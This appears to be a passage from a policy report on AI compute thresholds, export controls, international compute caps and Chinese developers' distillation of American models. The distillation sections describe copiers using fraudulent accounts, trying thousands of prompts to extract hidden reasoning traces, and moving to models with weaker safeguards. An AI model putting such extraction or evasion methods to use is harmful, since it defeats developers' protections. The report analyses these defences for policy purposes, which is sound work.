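| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission can add smaller models because of their capabilities or impact | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More duties for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More duties for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

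These laws place duties on developers but don't limit how much compute they may use. In the EU, developers above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks of their models, and protect the models against theft and tampering. California requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and New York requires it within 72 hours. In both states, the larger companies must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

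### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed for that capability falls 10-fold a year, developers could reach it with 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold, after one year, and with less after that. The same drop would take about two years at 3-fold a year and less than seven months at 60-fold. Developers could build models with the capability below California's threshold almost immediately.

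Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with more compute than the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, while gpt-oss-120b, a newer and more capable model, used less than half the threshold. The presumption therefore doesn't cover gpt-oss-120b, even though anyone can download it.

Growing compute budgets cause the opposite problem, because they push more models past a fixed threshold. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.5-fold a year, a developer that keeps using a tenth of the leader's compute will pass any fixed threshold about 18 months after the leader. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an updated threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi (2025) reported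 in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies.

A fixed threshold can thus cover too many models and too few at the same time. It applies to a growing number of developers well behind the frontier, but misses efficient models that are as capable as the leading models were when legislators set the threshold.

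### Two purposes that pull apart

Catch-up gains do little to weaken a compute threshold meant to identify frontier developers, because leaders also become more efficient and still tend to have the largest training runs. That threshold has to rise as leaders use more compute, but one meant to contain a given capability has to fall as the capability takes less compute to reproduce.

A single compute threshold cannot be used for long both to identify frontier models and to contain a dangerous capability. Suppose 10²⁶ FLOP is the right threshold for both purposes at first. After two years of 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute, the threshold for identifying frontier models should be about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the compute needed for the dangerous capability has fallen 10-fold a year, the threshold for containing it should be 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2,000 times lower.

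California's law is mainly designed to identify the most advanced models. Its stated aims include "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and it requires a state department to recommend updates every year to keep the definition current. The legislature also recognised that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk, which may require another law. The EU also defines high-impact capabilities relative to those of the most advanced models. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it.

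Compute is only a rough guide to who is at the frontier. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, California's threshold would cover Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which scored slightly higher.

Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend using compute only as an initial filter. Models above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, such as tests and risk assessments, which would help determine what precautions they need. A big advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the researcher Sara Hooker considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Her objection is strong against relying on a threshold for containment, but weaker against using one to decide which models to examine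 first.

### Fixed, falling and capability-based thresholds

A regulator who wants to contain a capability could lower the compute threshold on a schedule, or regulate any model that shows the capability in tests.

| | Fixed compute threshold | Falling compute threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient training | Misses more capable models each year | Keeps up if it falls fast enough | Stays accurate, but more developers reach it |
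| Distillation | Makes the threshold outdated sooner | Has to fall faster, especially in fields where distillation works well | Stays accurate if tests cover the right abilities |
| More inference compute | Misses the extra capability | Misses the extra capability | Depends on how much compute the testers use |

A falling threshold eventually covers too many people. If it fell 10-fold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would reach 10²³ in three years. The Commission uses 10²³ as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose, and considers it typical of models with only a billion parameters. A hundred chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second could complete a training run of that size in less than 12 days. Regulators would have to supervise many universities and small companies. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement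 starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Capability thresholds avoid this problem but depend on good tests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues against using tests as the main trigger for a pause, because they can't cover every risk from an advanced model. It recommends using tests instead to decide when to change the compute threshold. This combination seems sensible as long as regulators also test some models below the threshold, since they may otherwise not find out that smaller models have become dangerous. The EU's power to add models because of their capabilities could help.

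Distillation creates a loophole in compute thresholds that is hard to close. A student model can benefit from a teacher trained with far more compute than the threshold while adding almost nothing to its own count. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data they later discard, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher uses 100 billion parameters per token and generates 400 billion tokens, the top of the estimated range for what MiniMax and Moonshot together collected from Claude. At two FLOP per parameter per token, generating them takes 8 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1 percent of the EU threshold.

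New York's original act dealt with this more directly by also covering models made by "knowledge distillation", which the National Law Review describes as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the legislature removed this provision when it amended the act. The provision would have covered some models that a compute threshold misses, but the state might have struggled to prove that a developer had secretly trained on another company's model.

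Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one, or letting a model reason for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), examine such loopholes but still think thresholds are useful for identifying potentially dangerous models early. The EU, California and New York narrow some of these loopholes by counting fine-tuning together with the original training run.

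Longer reasoning is harder to regulate because it requires no extra training. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold law attaches duties to inference compute. A training threshold treats Claude Opus 5.5 the same at low and maximum effort, although its scores at the two settings are far apart. A capability test can detect the difference, but only if the testers spend as much on inference as a determined user would.

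### Do efficiency gains defeat export controls?

Critics of export controls argue that Chinese developers can make up for missing chips with better methods. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the industry analyst Brendan Burke as saying that having less compute led Chinese developers to make the attention calculation about ten times more efficient. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company measures how businesses use AI, says that Chinese models handle about 75 percent of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones.

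This is good evidence that export controls can't keep a fixed capability out of China for long. If the compute needed for a capability falls 10-fold a year, a developer with a tenth as many chips can reach it only about a year later. A shortage of chips also doesn't stop anyone who can download a suitable model and run it on a small cluster.

It is much weaker evidence that Chinese developers will draw level. Attention is only one part of a model's computation, and Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so American companies can use them too. When both sides become more efficient, the one with more compute stays ahead. By the earlier formula for calendar lag, doubling the leader's compute advantage adds about 3.6 months to its lead if effective compute grows 10-fold a year, and about 2.4 months if it grows 30-fold. Export controls therefore gain less time when AI progresses faster,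 but each doubling still adds about 3 points to the capability gap on the made-up scale.

Figures from 2026 suggest that the American compute advantage is still large. Osmonbekov cites a White House report that puts the American share of the world's AI compute at 74 percent, close to Epoch AI's estimate. Parrack put the ratio at about nine to one between the two countries and 3.5 to one between their leading companies. The company ratio matters more for who trains the best model, and the national ratio matters more for how widely each country can use AI.

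These ratios don't show how much of the difference comes from export controls, because nobody can observe what the ratios would be without them. American companies also spend much more, so they would probably have more chips even if China could buy whatever it wanted. If the controls doubled the ratio between the leading companies, then at 10-fold yearly growth they would account for less than four months of the American lead.

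Fewer chips also mean fewer experiments. Josephson expects export controls to slow the discovery of methods that help only at large scale, while other improvements continue. DeepSeek-V3 complicates this argument, because DeepSeek developed it under export controls and Josephson thinks its most important methods help only at large scale. Evidently the controls left DeepSeek with enough compute to make some such methods work. More chips might have let it do so sooner, but there is no way to check.

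Limits on deployment may become more important than limits on training. If two countries had the same model and the same kind of chips, the one with nine times as much compute could run up to nine times as many copies. That would be a large advantage once AI agents do much of the work in research or cyber defence, and better training methods wouldn't remove it. More efficient inference would help both countries, but the one with less compute could narrow the gap if its models needed less compute per copy than the other's.

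Chinese models may also appear efficient partly because they learned from the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. US agencies say distillation let DeepSeek understate what its training cost, while China's foreign ministry calls the accusations "groundless". If the agencies are right, a developer with few chips and no stronger model to learn from can do less than DeepSeek's low training cost suggests. Chip controls don't address distillation, since a company needs only access to a model to collect its answers.

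Export controls are therefore better at preserving a relative lead than at keeping any one capability from spreading. They can also make international agreements on AI easier to achieve, regardless of the lead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that when fewer countries have large amounts of compute, an agreement needs fewer governments to work.

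### Why an international cap has to fall

An international limit would go further than current laws by banning large training runs. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed an early worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. MIRI researchers later drafted a more detailed agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI.

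*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a plan based on that draft. Governments would ban training runs above a cap, move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let other countries check compliance. Barnett focuses on training because a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can reliably prove that its developer has deleted every copy.

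Efficiency gains weaken this plan. The cap has to fall to keep developers from training dangerous models legally, and monitoring has to cover smaller clusters to keep people from training them in secret. The table shows how many chips a secret project would need to train a model within a year to a level of capability that originally required 10²⁶ FLOP. It assumes each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second without interruption.

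| Years of efficiency gains | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 chips | 3,200 chips | 3,200 chips |
| 1 | 1,100 | 320 | 53 |
| 2 | 350 | 32 | 1 |
| 3 | 120 | 3 | less than 1 |

At the faster rates, inspectors would soon have to look for single racks of chips or even single chips. Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

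The slower rates are more realistic for capabilities that no model has yet. If a cap worked, there would be no stronger model to distill such a capability from. Researchers would also find it harder to discover methods whose benefits appear only in large training runs. But even if efficiency improved 3-fold a year, the cap would have to fall to a ninth of its original level within two years to stay as restrictive.

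Several small clusters can also train a model together. Scher and Thiergart warn that secret projects might spread one training run across sites with about 5,000 chips or fewer each. One remedy is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but have only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow to share the updates that training requires. This prevents groups from training together, but each group could still train on its own. If training efficiency improves 10-fold a year, 128 chips would be enough to train the model in the table after about 17 months.

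### Why some proposals restrict research

Inspectors can't keep searching for ever smaller clusters, so some proposals also try to slow efficiency gains. Suppose inspectors can reliably find any cluster with more than 32 chips, and training a dangerous model currently takes 3,200 chips running for a year. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, a developer could train the model on an undetected cluster after two years. Slowing the gains to 3-fold a year would extend this to just over four years, and 1.5-fold to more than 11. Efficiency gains are also almost impossible to reverse, because governments can't make people forget a method the way they can confiscate chips.

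Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The limits would cover work on distributed training and work that makes AI more capable in general, and would ideally exempt safe, specialised uses. That boundary would be hard to draw because a better way to filter training text, for example, might improve a medical model and a dangerous one equally.

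Enforcement would be harder still. Inspectors can count chips, but a researcher can develop an idea with a notebook and a few small experiments. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. This might be manageable because relatively few people can advance the frontier, and a secret government programme would have trouble hiring them without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes.

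Interviews would be of little use if AI systems could do the research themselves. A small group with enough chips to run such a system could keep improving its methods without hiring anyone. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to stop development before AI can automate AI research. There may be little time to put such limits in place, given how much of Anthropic's research Claude already leads.

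## Limits on distillation, model access and published methods

Chip controls don't stop a trailing developer from learning from a leader's models or papers. During 2026, American AI companies and the US government tried to restrict that kind of learning too, mostly by making distillation harder. There is now good evidence that Chinese developers collected answers from American models on a huge scale. It is less clear whether anyone can stop them, or whether stopping them would delay them much.

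### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic made a broader accusation on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which describes more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) between Claude and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers.

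Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms to link the accounts to the companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

On 23 April the White House issued a memorandum from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The Next Web reported that it committed the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold those who copy their models accountable. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios accepted that copied models lack the full capabilities of the originals.

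According to a report carried by Euronext, Anthropic next accused people affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. It made the accusation in a letter of 10 June to two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger figures. All the numbers in the table are minimums.

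| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million (May–July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May–July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

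A seventh company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Alibaba averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day in the period covered by the June letter and about 1.6 million a day in the period covered by the September report. The public accusation evidently didn't stop Alibaba, though some of the increase may be due to Anthropic getting better at recognising its accounts.

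These counts overstate how much new training text the companies got. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and Moonshot presented Claude's answers to them as coming from its Kimi models. Both companies saved exchanges for training, but some of this traffic also served paying customers. Interconnects made a similar point about the February figures, arguing that most distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data.

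Even so, the amounts of data are large. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Interconnects assumed MiniMax's and Moonshot's were, they contained roughly 1.4 to 3.7 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained its distilled R1 models on about 4 billion tokens.

### What the September advisory can show

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Anthropic's September report covers all of these except StepFun. The agencies also list models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as sources, so the advisory goes beyond what Anthropic could have seen on its own servers.

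The dates in the section on DeepSeek are inconsistent with the models' release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 were released. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, all after the period the agencies give.

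The later teacher models could have contributed only to DeepSeek's 2025 updates of the two models, and the agencies' end date is too early even for those updates. Distillation from the listed models can't explain how the original R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, but neither was a reasoning model, and o1, the most obvious teacher, isn't on the list.

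The claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 is also uncertain. The only distillation case in Anthropic's report that involved its Fable or Mythos models is Z.ai's attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot would not have needed fake accounts to learn from it.

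The advisory supports the claim that several Chinese companies collected data widely, but it is weak evidence of which data went into which model. It contains no logs, samples or training records that an outsider could check. Anthropic's report is more specific about methods and dates, but outsiders cannot check most of it either.

### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory the next day, calling the allegations groundless and without legal basis (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

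The ministry has a point about distillation, since developers routinely distill their own models and many open-weight models have licences that let others distill them. But this doesn't answer the complaint about fake identities, stolen card details and stolen access credentials, which would be wrong whatever the accounts were used for.

Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory on human-machine interaction at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, made a different criticism. Chen and Li quote Liu as saying that Washington treats commercial competition as a security matter and ties companies' technical work to the Chinese government and military to justify more sanctions. The advisory is open to this criticism because the agencies write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns but publish no evidence for it. Anthropic found that some of the requests Moonshot and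 DeepSeek forwarded came from police and probably military users, which shows that the companies have such customers but does not show that the state directed the copying.

### Bills and sanctions

The main proposal in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced on 15 April. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, arguing that it would give the United States more time to develop AI safely.

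The government could also act without a new law by putting the companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. As of 15 October, it had not listed them for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

Sanctions would discourage copying by companies that want American chips, software or customers. They would have less effect on a company that already does without all three. A developer that buys conversations from a reseller can also deny knowing where they came from. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures, and nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off access to the Chinese open models they build on.

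IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the White House should address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Anthropic goes further, claiming that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because copying at scale takes advanced chips. This is only partly right, because chips matter much more for the pretraining before distillation and the reinforcement learning after it than for distillation itself. Training a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token on a trillion tokens of collected text takes about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, around 6 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of R1's training compute.

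### Account checks and detection

AI companies' own defences have changed faster than the law. The simplest is to check users' identities. When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from a country it doesn't serve, it can demand proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. This stops casual copying and makes each fake account more expensive, but it also burdens honest customers, especially those who travel, use privacy services or have trouble proving who they are.

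Checks on individual accounts work badly against resellers who control thousands of them. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba soon moved to another group. Uren (2026) takes a pessimistic view in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

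Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across many accounts. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of near-copies from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. Pattern detection can identify the organisation behind a campaign, and Anthropic can then ban all of its known accounts together. But a pattern takes time to appear, and the copier keeps whatever it has collected by then. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes activity that began in the first week of July.

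### Hiding the reasoning

Both companies now concentrate on protecting their models' reasoning traces, which customers see only as summaries. Copiers have responded by trying to trick the models into repeating the full traces.

Two experiments suggest that hiding the reasoning reduces what a student learns. Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The student scored 80.4 percent when trained on the full reasoning and 71.8 percent when trained on summaries, according to the business reporter 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. OpenAI ran a similar comparison on programming and defensive security. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that students trained on the exact reasoning again did better, even after some reinforcement learning.

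The 8.6-point difference is meaningful, but a student that scores 71.8 percent can still fix most of the problems. The comparison doesn't include the student's score before any distillation, so it doesn't show how much the summaries helped. If that score was 70 percent, summaries barely help a copier, but if it was 50 percent, they provide more than two-thirds of the benefit of the full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also gives little protection on tasks such as writing or translation, where the final answer is most of what a student needs.

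Both companies report large improvements in hiding the reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract it succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that new measures reduced the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. The measures include a filter that blocks extraction attempts and a rule that stops newer accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation.

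An average success rate can be misleading here, because a copier can keep using whichever methods work. Anthropic caught one developer testing more than 12,000 ways of asking for the reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the developer used the few that worked in a larger campaign. One reliable method that Anthropic hasn't noticed could undo most of the improvement.

The exchanges that remain after restrictions could still be useful for distillation. Cutting Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 90 to 99 percent would leave between 1.5 and 15 million, compared with the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. Anthropic's counts also include only the copying it detects.

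These measures also have drawbacks for customers and for Anthropic. Anthropic's filter wrongly blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 legitimate requests, but a customer who sends a million could still have up to 1,000 blocked. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests, which discourages repeated attempts but also makes customers pay for legitimate requests blocked by mistake. Some developers had to rewrite software that relied on editing past conversations. Anthropic says it lost meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning copiers away.

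O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it. When an AI agent works alone for hours, its reasoning often contains the first sign that it has gone wrong, and a customer who can't read it may notice only after the agent has deleted something important. Academic researchers who study how models reason lose the same information. A company could reduce this problem by showing full reasoning to customers it has checked, though each of them could leak it.

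### Altering answers

The US agencies also recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. The aim is to make the collected data less useful without alerting the copier, who might otherwise open new accounts.

Altering a model's answers to hinder distillation is hard to do well, because the altered text has to remain correct and natural but teach badly. Developers already discard wrong answers before training, so in mathematics and programming a copier would filter out crude errors automatically. Rewording an answer while keeping its meaning does little to stop a student model from learning from it. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) work on this problem for reasoning traces. They treat the risk of detection as part of it, since a copier who recognises altered traces can throw them away. The agencies themselves warn that Chinese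 companies have sophisticated ways to check the quality of what they collect.

Giving a customer a deliberately worse answer because of a mistaken suspicion is worse than mistakenly blocking the request, because the customer may rely on the answer in a product or a medical study without ever finding out. A customer whose request is blocked knows that something happened and can complain. Companies should have to be much surer of their suspicions before they alter an answer than before they refuse to give one.

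### Sharing intelligence

One company's defences can shift the copying to another company. Z.ai tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Anthropic observed Z.ai's employees choosing these two models expressly because their protections were weaker. Interconnects notes that much data processing can be done on many companies' models, even if one tends to be best.

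Companies can make it harder for a copier to switch from one provider to another by telling each other which accounts and networks they have caught copying their models. The US agencies recommend such sharing, and the government promised to help with it in the April memorandum. But competitors who exchange information about customers risk breaking competition law. RANE (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Congress to clarify the antitrust rules for this reason in its June letter. Clearer rules would need to limit sharing, because companies could use a shared blacklist to shut out a smaller rival, and a customer banned by one company in error might lose access to all of them.

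Information sharing among developers doesn't prevent distillation from open-weight models. A Chinese follower can download another Chinese company's open-weight model and train on its outputs without anyone's permission. That model may itself have learned from Claude.

### Holding back models

The most complete protection against distillation is to withhold the model from the public. By September, when only selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill either model, whereas attempts to distill its public models had involved hundreds of millions of exchanges.

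The limit didn't keep the capability from spreading for long, though. Within about five months of Mythos 5's release, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it in AISI's hacking tests. Moonshot may have learned from public American models such as Fable 5, or it may have relied mainly on its own research. Anthropic's experiments make the first explanation plausible. They showed that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges collected from the teacher model contain little on those subjects, because better general reasoning helps in those areas too.

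To slow followers much, a leader would therefore have to hold back its strong general models as well as the ones with obviously dangerous skills. Customers would go without better tools, and the company would lose the income that pays for its next model. If only one company held back, its customers could switch to a rival whose model is equally good and easier to copy. Outside researchers would also have less chance to find faults before a capability becomes common.

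### Keeping methods secret

Leaders can also publish less about how they train their models. Suppose a leader's methods improve 3-fold a year and the leader keeps each one secret for six months. Its training is then about 1.7 times as efficient as that of a follower who copies every method as soon as it is public. If effective compute grows 10-fold a year, the secrecy adds just under three months to the follower's lag.

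In practice the gain is probably smaller, because secrets leak and developers can learn a lot from a successful product alone, as the quick imitation of AlphaFold 2 showed. Secrecy works best for methods that cannot be inferred from the product and take a lot of compute to discover.

The leading companies already keep most such methods to themselves, so more secrecy may achieve little. It would also make it harder for outsiders to judge how dangerous the companies' work is. When a published assessment lacks its most informative evidence, as METR's study of Anthropic's research does, governments and the public have to trust its conclusion without seeing the reasons for it.

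Developers could sensibly withhold methods that mainly raise capability and publish those that mainly make models safer. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI described their defences against distillation partly so that other companies could copy them. But many methods improve both capability and safety. A better way to train a model's reasoning, for instance, might also make that reasoning easier to monitor.

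### Whose interests the restrictions serve

The companies that complain about distillation have a lot of money at stake. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026) connects Anthropic's dispute with Alibaba to its stock market listing, since investors want to know whether a cheaper rival can copy what they are paying for. A company in that position has reason to present competition as a security threat and to exaggerate how decisive the copying is.

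That is a reason to check Anthropic's claims about how much the data helped, which nobody has measured independently. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the copying happened, since several American companies and the government report it, and Anthropic turned away paying customers because of it. The safety argument is also partly right. A developer that copies a model's abilities doesn't automatically copy its safeguards, and once it publishes the weights, nobody can add them for every user. But the same argument applies to releasing any dangerous model without safeguards, including one that a Chinese company built entirely by itself.

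The restrictions may also achieve little if, as Millidge argues, followers can hire domestic experts to produce replacement data. That would cost more than using Claude's answers, so the restrictions would probably still cause some delay and extra expense. In Gan's model, halving every flow of knowledge from the leader adds only three or four months to a 12-month catch-up time.

If the recent defences work as well as Anthropic and OpenAI report, the next Chinese models will help show how much their developers depended on distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro does not test this, because Moonshot released it on 23 October and so had probably collected most of the training data before the defences took full effect.

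### Licensed distillation

Leading developers could also sell other developers the right to train on their models' outputs, an arrangement called *licensed distillation*. The contract might exclude material on hacking and biology, require the student model to pass safety tests, or forbid publication of its weights.

Authorised distillation already exists on a smaller scale. CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI offers tools that let business customers train custom versions of its models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation but says it is hard to deter the adversarial kind without discouraging the authorised kind. A licence would make the difference clear, because the leading developer would know who was collecting its models' answers and why.

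Licences would still depend on the other defences, because a developer that can get the same answers for less through a reseller has little reason to buy a licence and accept its conditions unless unauthorised copying is difficult. The conditions are also hard to enforce abroad, and impossible to enforce on the public once a student model's weights are publicly available. If the aim is to preserve a lead, selling licences works against it by helping followers catch up.

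Giving Chinese developers a licence to distil Claude or GPT would conflict with current policy, since Anthropic refuses to sell them any access on national security grounds. Such a licence is more practical for universities and smaller companies in the United States and allied countries. Some of them now build on Chinese open-weight models because they have few good alternatives, and a licence would let them train their own.
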